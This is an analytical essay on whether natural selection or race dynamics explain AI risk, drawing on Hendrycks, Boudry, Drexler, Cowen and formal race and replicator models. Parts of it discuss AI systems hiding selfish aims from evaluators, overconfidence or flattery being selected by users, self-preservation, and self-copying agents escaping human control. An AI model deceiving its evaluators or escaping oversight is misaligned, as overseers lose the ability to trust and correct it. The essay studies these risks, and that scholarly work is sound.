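Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in a 2009 book using "Darwinian spaces", whose dimensions are features that a population can have to different degrees, such as how accurately individuals are copied and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Populations that score highly on all the relevant features are paradigm cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly have offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

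Four dimensions matter most for AI.

| | Paradigm cases in nature | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of variation** | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
| **Size of steps** | Mostly small | Small adjustments and entirely new designs |
| **Copying between lineages** | Little or none | Common, through publications, shared code and open models |
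| **Foresight in selection** | None | Varies among developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never says whether new variants will come from copying errors or from designers. Computers copy files so accurately that errors are unlikely to supply much variation, so most of it would have to come from designers. This weakens at least one standard expectation about evolution, that average fitness rises, which biologists can show under certain conditions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs, in which each AI system helps to design its successors. In this model, average fitness need not rise without further assumptions. Still, developers who change a model on purpose don't foresee everything the change will do, so deliberate changes can also have effects that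 nobody intended.

Step size matters because selection builds complex traits by accumulating small improvements. A developer who starts again with a new design may discard those improvements, and Boudry and Friederich expect many such leaps in AI. They also note that a single small mutation can have a large effect, such as giving an animal an extra limb. Conversely, an AI model with a new architecture may behave much like the old one because it learned from the same data. We therefore have to judge the size of a step separately for each trait.

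AI lineages also mix. Drexler (2026) observes in *The Resource Frame* that bats could never borrow the wings that birds evolved, whereas an AI team can adopt another team's invention as soon as it appears. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. That is true of selection between whole lineages, since a lab gains less from a good idea that its rivals can copy at once, but it is less clear for selection on single traits. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. A selfish trait in AI could similarly spread through shared data or code to otherwise unrelated models, provided the trait itself makes that data or code more attractive to copy.

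Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Foresight can guide what a designer changes and what a selector keeps. They think the selector's foresight matters more, because someone who dislikes aggression can breed it out even if every variant arose by chance.

Darwin recognised a case between methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, and natural selection. In what he called unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best, and the breed changes although no one planned it. Much of the selection on AI systems is probably unconscious in this sense. Someone who switches to a more agreeable chatbot isn't trying to shape the next generation of chatbots, but the developer may build on whichever version kept its users. People control the copying without foreseeing the results, so their control is only weak reassurance unless they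 also notice harmful traits and dislike them.

Foresight can even make things worse if it has the wrong target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways in which a population might adjust to a changed environment. It can rely on selection alone, add learning that offspring inherit, or let each agent generate several variants of itself, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the last method is fastest. But if the evaluation rewards the wrong thing, the agents converge on the wrong behaviour, and testing more variants speeds this up.

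In the model, members of a lineage choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the members choose it, the lineage's average logarithmic growth falls short of the best possible by

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The shortfall is zero when f equals p. Suppose that the first action succeeds 70 percent of the time but the evaluation assumes 50 percent. Directed search will quickly bring f to 0.5, at which point the evaluation shows nothing left to improve. The true shortfall is about 0.08, so the lineage grows roughly 8 percent less per generation than it could. Natural selection, which responds to actual results, can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. (The correct behaviour here is whatever makes the lineage grow, which need not be good for people.)

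### Whether competition leaves breeders any choice

Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in an appendix, where he explains why he ignores the distinction between natural selection and the artificial selection that breeders practise. He quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". The philosophers Gustavo Caponi and Robert Brandon go further and call artificial selection a type of natural selection, a view that *The causes of COVID-19* cites with approval. Boudry and Friederich dispute none of this, since they regard the label as a verbal matter and object only when someone predicts traits from it.

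Hendrycks's more substantial argument is that people in a race don't select freely. A company that must beat its rivals will keep the AI system that performs best, even if its managers would prefer another. Once people depend on a system, they may also be unable to replace it, just as no one could now shut down the internet and build a more secure one. Hendrycks concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

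Dairy farming is a good test of this reasoning. Farmers face stiff competition, and one who kept poor milkers out of affection might well go out of business. Yet this pressure hasn't produced cows that scheme against farmers, because the market rewards milk. The breeder's lack of freedom doesn't determine which traits spread, so Hendrycks also needs the premise that competition rewards selfish traits in AI. His example of companies that copy successful agents without noticing that the agents break the law supports that premise, but it works because the companies don't notice, and would work just as well if they were under no pressure.

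Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, other things being equal. The breeding argument also has a gap, because other things may not be equal in a race. A lab that finds such signs a week before a launch may go ahead anyway. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear energy became safer despite competition, but they grant that AI may be harder to regulate.

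However, a lab that knowingly releases a faulty system is taking the kind of risk that the race argument describes, not selecting blindly. If the people who choose among AI systems know about a selfish trait, their incentives explain why it spreads. Selection may help explain the spread if they don't know about the trait. What the breeders know therefore matters more to the explanation than whether they are in charge, which both sides argue about at length.

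### Selfishness that hides from the breeder

A selfish AI system that understood how people were judging it might behave well until they had approved it. Hendrycks mentions this as a limit on artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the argument is close to circular. A system can conceal selfish aims only if it already has them, and selection was supposed to explain how it came to have them. For the explanation to be Darwinian, they say, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

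The objection is strong against the claim that a system has secret plans, but weaker if deception is defined by behaviour, as Hendrycks defines selfishness. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry himself mentions moths that have deceptive wing markings but no idea that they are deceiving anyone. The first such moth needed only slightly misleading wings, which could arise by chance, and selection then explains why the markings became common.

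The same could happen with AI models. Suppose two models have equal ability, but one, by an accident of training, sounds surer of its answers than it should. Evaluators score it 7 and the other 6, so the developer builds on the overconfident one. This can happen without either model having been selfish beforehand. Harris derives the more general result that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats tests of a model's values as a selection pressure, and examines how likely a malevolent model is to pass them and influence the next generation.

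These models rebut the charge of circularity, but they don't supply the evidence that critics ask for. Harris's result depends on deception being an advantage, and Boudry argues that so far it has been a disadvantage, because labs retrain AI models that appear deceptive and select against the behaviour in later releases. That description is fair, but it covers only the deception that labs find.

### What users reward

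In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar doubt in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He pointed out that people recommend and reproduce the AI systems that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. AI should therefore evolve to please people, at least for a while. Some users may want a ruthless assistant, but most employers don't look for ruthless employees.

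Cowen added that people can discipline AI systems with contracts, as they do one another. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which an employer can't fully observe how hard an employee works. Suppose a shop's owner charges the manager a fixed rent and lets the manager keep the profit. The manager bears the whole cost of slacking, so a manager who doesn't mind risk will work as hard as the owner wants. A manager who dislikes risk will give up some of the profit for a steadier income, and will then slack somewhat. Cowen thought that people might be able to manage AI agents in the same way, and that they would stop investing in agents that did no work at all.

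Such contracts require an agent that wants something people can withhold. A chatbot has no use for a share of the profits. People can withhold further use and copying from it, but that makes the contract a form of selection again, as Cowen partly recognised.

His sharpest complaint was that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent but offered only verbal arguments, although economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built one that includes human rewards. In their model, some AI systems spend part of their resources on helping people, and others spend everything on replicating. Helping people in general gives a system no advantage, since rival systems share the benefits of a flourishing human population without contributing. But copies of the same model may all fail together,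 and they may then need people to restore them. If people restore mainly the helpful ones, being helpful improves a model's chances of surviving such a failure.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model's copies double each year if they only replicate and grow by 50 percent if they help people. In one year out of ten, a shared failure stops every copy, and people restart only the helpful ones. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which ends it. A lineage of only helpful copies grows by about 44 percent a year in the long run. Long-run growth is highest, at about 55 percent a year, when 40 percent of the copies are helpful.

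Selection would therefore favour some helpfulness, even though it slows growth in ordinary years. But if people also restarted more than about 31 percent of the unhelpful copies by mistake, or if that share could restart themselves, the fastest-growing lineage would be one that never helped.

Lo and Zhao find both limits in their full model. Selection doesn't favour helpfulness if people are too poor at telling which systems deserve help, or if the systems can recover well enough on their own. People may also stop judging AI systems, because doing so takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if some helpfulness persists, it may not be enough for humans to survive. So the model supports Cowen's argument while AI systems depend on people, and Hendrycks's pessimism if that dependence ends. The model also assumes that helping people reduces how often a system is copied. At present, systems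 usually get copied because they please people, so Cowen's case is stronger today than the model suggests.

### What selection acts on

Cowen found it mildly reassuring that AI evolves to please people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, considers this the main danger. He independently reached Boudry and Friederich's view that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals. But he thinks systems that are very good at giving people what they seem to want could weaken human judgment and independence. Addictive social media algorithms, which have no aims of their own, already do some of this harm.

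Drexler gives a further reason to doubt that AI systems will acquire a drive to survive. Biological evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that doesn't stay alive long enough leaves no offspring. Self-preservation therefore underlies everything else that animals do. In machine learning, he argues, selection works on other things:

- parameters (a model's weights), which training adjusts to reduce errors on its tasks
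- architectures, which researchers keep if they learn efficiently
- training procedures and datasets, which developers keep if they reliably produce useful behaviour

None of these criteria rewards an individual system for continuing to exist. It can even be hard to say what the individual is, because many products now combine dozens of models that start up for a single task and then stop. In training, even a failed intermediate state of a model provides information about how to improve it, whereas a failed organism contributes nothing to later generations.

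Drexler accepts that AI systems can act to preserve themselves. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce patterns that reflect those desires. But he argues that such behaviour depends on context and that developers can change it, unlike a drive around which the whole system is organised.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) partly supports him. It identifies gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. But it adds that developers and users may also discard whole agents based on how they perform after release, and that this pressure could become more important. Drexler also accepts that people deploy systems based on how useful they are. Selection therefore acts on whole systems as well as on their parts, even if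 training currently shapes behaviour far more.

Selection can favour a system's survival even if survival is nobody's training objective. Lions don't have reproductive success as an objective either, and Hendrycks's hard-to-remove systems could outlast the others without one. His argument also doesn't require any single system to persist, because on his definition information is what spreads.

Boudry borrows Drexler's point to argue that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This claim is too strong, because if a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, or builds on the model that users rated highest, an answer that misleads users into rating it well can affect the next version. The effect may be small compared with the rest of training, but it is the sort of feedback that Boudry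 says is missing.

### How close AI is to going feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect much the same selfishness Hendrycks predicts if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They use biologists' usual test for domestication, which is whether humans control reproduction. House cats count as incompletely domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. GPT-4, by contrast, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models.

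However, AI systems that escaped human control wouldn't necessarily be subject to blind selection. Highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why they would leave this to the clumsy process of evolution. Such systems could still be disastrous for people, but the disaster would then result from their goals and would not be evidence for the selection account.

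Müller and colleagues objected in their April article that control over AI is already dispersed. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and hobbyists, platforms and criminals all select for different things. They consider this closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry replies that control over most domestication was dispersed too. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the older crops and breeds with no central plan. Dogs diversified because their owners had different tastes, and he thinks varied selectors would likewise make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. The reply works as long as selectors want different things, but not if one trait, such as holding users' attention, serves nearly all of them.

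The two sides also read current research differently. In Tierra, an artificial world, computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no one choosing among them. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards that kind of open evolution. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing a successor in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose. Boudry seems to be right that people set the standard. But the agents supply their own variation, so they would be closer to a feral state if people stopped choosing the tests.

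In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short version of Boudry's case, "Domesticated, not feral", along with a response by Müller and colleagues. They open with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to environmental harm. It holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures. Since the possible damage from AI includes the collapse of society, they want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks's intuition about the danger matches their own.

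Boudry answers that the principle counts a technology's risks and neglects its benefits. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution where opposition to nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. He allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify special caution. In any case, the principle concerns what to do under uncertainty and gives no reason to think that selfish AI is likely. The agreement among experts doesn't add much support either, since one of them made the argument in dispute.

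Boudry grants Müller and colleagues' point that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. Breeders could discard a poisonous potato once someone fell ill, but a rare failure in a widely used AI system might do far more damage before anyone could withdraw it. The long history of breeding without genetic knowledge is therefore only limited reassurance about AI.

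To judge how near feral systems are, Müller and colleagues rely on the experiments in which AI models copied themselves. Their April article had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" for AI was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of wild selection behind it, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, which was about known dangers that stricter regulation could have limited. Boudry's argument is stronger on the biology, since a system that can copy itself has not necessarily been selected for doing it well. But a population has to start copying itself before that selection can begin.

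Boudry thinks it is plausible that self-copying AI will eventually get loose, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That comparison holds best while feral systems need people to maintain their hardware, because a parasite that can live without its host has less to lose by killing it.

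Feral AI systems would at least start out with the traits that people had bred into them, as feral dogs do, but those traits might not last. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, helpful behaviour that people established through control gradually disappears after the controls end, unless people keep rewarding it.

For all their disagreement about timing, Boudry supports the ban on releasing self-replicating agents that Müller and colleagues propose. To enforce it, regulators could use the assessment that Rana and Singh propose, which checks a system of agents for five properties:

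- it can create new instances of itself
- its memories, code or instructions persist and pass to later instances
- it can produce variations, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- something, such as a benchmark or market success, favours some variants over others
- it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing or robots

A company's research agents could have all five while its staff still approved every copy. The agents would then be evolvable but domesticated. Rana and Singh therefore also propose firm limits, including a ban on systems acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. These limits come closest to marking the point where breeders lose control.

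## The case that the analogy only restates the game theory of races

Boudry and Friederich argue about what kind of selection acts on AI systems. A more radical critic would say there is no need to mention selection at all. Labs skip safety tests because doing so benefits them, and companies hand decisions to AI systems for the same reason. Anyone who knows the payoffs can predict this, and adding that the fittest survive changes only the vocabulary. Race models without any biology support this objection, and so does the mathematics of evolution, which often gives the same answer as the game it starts from.

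### Race models without evolution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

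A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real situation in 2013. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

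se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

(If this comes to more than 1, teams choose full safety.) With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give these risks, again for µ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
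|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but sometimes reduces it. When µ is 5, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If each team then knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five at enmity 0.5 lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

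The model includes no inheritance or copying, but it still supports specific advice. Governments could encourage teams to merge, build trust between them, and steer research towards methods that give reckless teams little advantage.

It is a static model, in which each team chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop their technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. Roughly, a firm continues if another year of development would raise its profits by 8 percent with a 5 percent risk of disaster, and it prefers to stop once the gain falls below the risk.

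If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop no later than the point at which either would stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. But if detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Firms can also race forever if they doubt that their rival is rational enough ever to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

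Fudenberg and Koh take their puzzle from a public exchange in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Incentives explain well why companies that would support a joint pause might not pause alone, and it is hard to see what natural selection would add.

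Some people dispute the payoffs assumed in the case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents that case as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing is riskier than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a well-informed actor would hold back out of self-interest. Evolutionary language would not settle this dispute over payoffs.

### How much of gradual disempowerment depends on selection

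Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a conclusion about as dark as Hendrycks's and cite him only as related work. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labour around 60 percent. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil revenue. Its police and army would also have fewer people who might refuse an order.

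Nearly all of this follows from incentives. Firms adopt AI because it is cheap and because their rivals adopt it, and states do the same. Kulveit and colleagues add that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a kind of selection, but it acts on firms and governments rather than on AI systems. Even if every AI system were a copy of one honest and obedient model, people would still lose their wages and leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also say that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

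Their chapter on culture differs in treating ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Until now, an idea that ruined its human hosts tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could weaken that limit. This conclusion doesn't follow from incentives alone, because ideas have no incentives.

One of their examples comes close to the selection account. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes slipped into a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. People shared the conversations because of Sydney's outbursts, so the trait contributed to its own spread. Companies now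 usually adjust their public models to suppress it.

Selection therefore matters to one of the three main parts of the argument, where it acts mostly on ideas. A critic could drop selection and keep most of the warning.

### The two-lab game as an evolutionary process

Classical game theory asks what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory imagines a whole population of players with fixed strategies, and supposes that strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The standard law for this is the replicator equation. In the form that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give for two strategies, with x as the share of players using the first, it is:

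rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff of first strategy − payoff of second)

Let x be the share of fast labs, and let labs meet at random and play the two-lab game. A fast lab gets 4 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, so on average it gets 4(1 − x) + x, or 4 − 3x. A careful lab gets 3 against a careful rival and nothing against a fast one, or 3 − 3x on average. The difference is 1 whatever the value of x, and the equation reduces to:

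rate of change of x = x(1 − x)

If 1 percent of labs are fast at the start, half are fast after about 4.6 units of time and 99 percent after about 9.2. The average payoff is 3 − 2x, where x is the share of fast labs, so it falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1 over that period. A 2-point fine for skipping tests turns the fast labs' 1-point advantage into a 1-point disadvantage, and they die out. All of this except the timing follows from the payoff table alone.

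The agreement is no accident of the numbers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The replicator equation has rest points, at which the shares of the strategies stop changing, and a rest point is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close. What Hofbauer and Sigmund call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory connects the two:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
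- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a Nash equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who deviated alone would lose by it, then a population that starts nearby will also move towards it.

None of these statements holds in reverse. A population made up only of careful labs is a rest point, since it contains no fast lab to copy, but a single fast newcomer can upset it. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* also mentions a general rule that a strategy always inferior to others never appears in an evolutionarily stable equilibrium, and this rules out being careful in the two-lab game.

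The replicator equation doesn't depend on biology either, since strategies can spread through learning or copying as well as inheritance. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the equation describes the limiting behaviour of players who compare payoffs and imitate one another. When managers copy the policies of more profitable competitors, the same mathematics describes how those policies spread and how genes do.

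Still, the equation sometimes shows something that a search for equilibria would miss. In some versions of rock-scissors-paper, the population spirals away from the only Nash equilibrium, and each strategy in turn becomes nearly universal before the next one replaces it. But this extra information is about how the players behave, which in a race means how labs behave.

### An evolutionary model of the AI race

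The same is true of the best-developed evolutionary model of an AI race, presented in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Pairs of developers advance through many rounds towards supremacy in some field of AI. Each round brings a small benefit, and the last one brings a large prize. Safe developers give up some payoff in every round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and move s times as fast, but one that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then repeat whatever their rival did last. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more.

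When supremacy is close, the prize outweighs everything else. If two safe developers each get a payoff of 1, two unsafe developers each get s(1 − p), because they develop s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 2s(1 − p), because it doesn't share the prize, and the safe one gets almost nothing.

Developers as a group do better if all of them are safe whenever 1 exceeds s(1 − p), which means:

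p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation leads towards safety under a stricter condition. Being safe has to pay better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so 1 + 0 must exceed 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which means:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two risk thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between these levels of risk, developers would all gain from acting safely but end up acting unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, they act safely anyway and regulation changes little. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm because it holds back developers who would all be better off moving fast. With more than two teams in a short race, the middle range widens so far that no level of risk is high enough to make developers act safely without regulation.

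In a long race, developers can be too cautious. The prize is so distant that the small benefits of each round matter more, and inspections make safe strategies prevail even where the risk is low and everyone would gain from more speed. In those cases, Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring and some encouragement of risk-taking. This advice calls for care because the model defines welfare as the average benefit to developers. A danger to the wider public would strengthen the case for regulation in both short and long races.

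The evolutionary treatment does add something here. Suppose the risk is 70 percent. Against a safe rival, a developer gets 1 by being safe and 0.9 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it gets 0 by being safe and 0.45 by being unsafe. Everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which will come about. Imitation favours the unsafe one, but game theorists can reach that answer without evolution by using risk dominance, which amounts to comparing how the two strategies do against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

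In this model, the conduct of developers evolves, and the AI systems are only a product. The model is a formal version of the race argument. The same is true of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of human participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress but added to a private risk, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A small evolutionary model with four strategies reproduced the effect of changing that cap. The findings help explain why people race, since participants' unsafe choices depended on how they had begun, what their opponent did and fear of falling behind, and only partly on their attitude to risk.

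### The same argument in economics

Economists had a similar dispute. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profits, and critics objected that no firm knows enough about the future to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could do without the assumption, because firms survive only if they make profits, whatever their managers intend.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long all the remaining traffic is on that road, and an onlooker might call those drivers far-sighted, although they were only lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any driver having changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing what the drivers think.

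According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists celebrate Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. The mainstream reading is the same redundancy objection, applied to economics. If selection leaves only firms that act as if they were maximising profits, economists may as well assume that firms maximise profits and leave selection out of the explanation.

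But Alchian claimed less than this. He argued that a firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, and that it may do so by luck. He borrowed an example from Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of merit, and a trait common among long-lived AI lineages may likewise be common by chance.

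Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's argument in 1952. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* traces her reasoning and its background. Penrose held that an analogy explains something only if the two cases have enough in common for the explanation of one to apply, at least in part, to the other. Firms differ from organisms because people run them for a purpose, usually to make money. Calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, when one could ask what its inventors were trying to do.

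Penrose also objected that biological language gives the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and draws attention away from human decisions. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that can bloom only if the gardener sacrifices the buds around it. AI companies could similarly use the selection account to present the results of their own choices as the work of nature, but such misuse wouldn't show the account to be false. Levallois thinks that Penrose's dislike of social Darwinism contributed to her scepticism, and reports that she later softened, telling the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

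Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen are among the main defenders of generalised Darwinism, which applies variation, inheritance and selection to social life as well as to organisms. In a 2007 debate with Richard Nelson, a founder of modern evolutionary economics, they preferred to derive testable hypotheses from a general theory, while Nelson wanted to start from the facts of economic change and build a theory around them. But they have also argued that generalised Darwinism is not enough, since its principles leave open how inheritance and selection work in any particular field. For AI, this means we cannot tell from Lewontin's conditions which traits survive retraining or what makes customers choose one model over another.

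Penrose's objection is strong where people know what they are choosing, as a company does when it hires cheaper labour or skips a test. It is weaker for Alchian's travellers, whose motives explain why they left Chicago but not why they are all on one road. That depends on where they could get petrol.

### Where the two accounts part

In the earlier flattery example, three models scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for flattery, and developers made one, two and three copies of them, respectively. Now suppose that every lab is fast. The two-lab game has reached its equilibrium and gives no reason to expect further change as long as the payoffs stay the same. But if the copies are exact and developers keep building on the models in the same proportions, average flattery rises from 0.40 to about 0.47 in one generation, then to 0.51 and 0.54 in the next two, without any lab changing its strategy.

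A defender of the redundancy objection will reply that this game has too few strategies. If each lab can choose between a frank model and a flattering one, and the flattering one has a higher payoff, game theory also predicts the rise of flattering models. That is correct if the labs can tell which models flatter. Any trait that a lab can see and choose can become a strategy in a game, and then the two accounts coincide.

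A lab cannot adopt a strategy about something it doesn't notice, however. Suppose the number of copies that developers make of a model, w, depends on a quality they can see, q, and on a trait they cannot see, z:

w = a + bq + kz

Here b measures how strongly developers favour visible quality, k measures how much the hidden trait itself helps a model to gain successors, for example by bringing users back, and a is a constant. Suppose also that copies keep a fraction h of whatever sets their original apart from the average. The Price equation then gives:

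change in mean z = h × [b Cov(q, z) + k Var(z)] / w̄

Var(z), the variance of the hidden trait, measures how much models differ in that trait. In the example, the number of copies is exactly five times the flattery score, so k is 5 and visible quality has no effect. The variance is about 0.027 and the average number of copies is 2. If copies are exact, h is 1 and flattery rises by about 0.067, as before. If retraining removes half of the inherited differences, flattery rises by about 0.033. If it removes all of them, flattery does not rise, however much users enjoy it.

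The race argument helps explain b, because hurried labs judge their models mainly by visible performance. When better models also happen to flatter more, the term with b increases flattery through hitchhiking. But no payoff table for labs contains k or h, which depend on how users respond to a trait and how much of it survives from one model to the next.

| Trait of an AI system | Race argument | Selection account |
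|---|---|---|
| Visible, and profitable to the lab | Spreads | Spreads |
| Hidden, inherited and helpful to adoption | No specific prediction | Spreads and accumulates |
| Hidden and helpful to adoption, but not inherited | No specific prediction | Does not accumulate |
| Hidden and inherited, but irrelevant to adoption | No specific prediction | Spreads only by chance or hitchhiking |

The critic's one remaining good reply is that a poor measure can explain a bad result without the evolutionary analogy. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure". If a lab wants good models but judges them by users' ratings, and flattery raises ratings, the lab will get models that flatter users.

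This seems right for a single release. The selection account becomes useful when later models inherit from earlier ones, because a small advantage can then build up over several releases. It also changes what to expect when the lab corrects its measure. Suppose the lab does this after the third generation, so that flattery no longer affects which models it copies. If copies are exact, average flattery stops rising but stays at 0.54, because the models have inherited it. Someone who blamed only the measure might expect the correction to remove the flattery.

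### Changing the payoffs or controlling the copies

The two accounts also suggest different remedies. A 2-point fine for skipping safety tests makes both labs in the two-lab game careful. If the tests measure flattery, labs can see it and the fine may deal with both problems. If the tests measure something else, all the labs pass them and flattery rises by 0.067 as before. But if developers made two copies of each of the three models, average flattery would stay at 0.40 even with every lab racing.

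A pause would have a similar gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only developing more advanced technology is dangerous, so the danger ends once both firms stop. On the selection account, companies that had stopped building larger models could still adapt their old ones, releasing variants and dropping those that proved unpopular, and a hidden trait could continue to spread among the variants. A treaty would also have to cover this ordinary product work, which is much harder to define and inspect than the size of new models.

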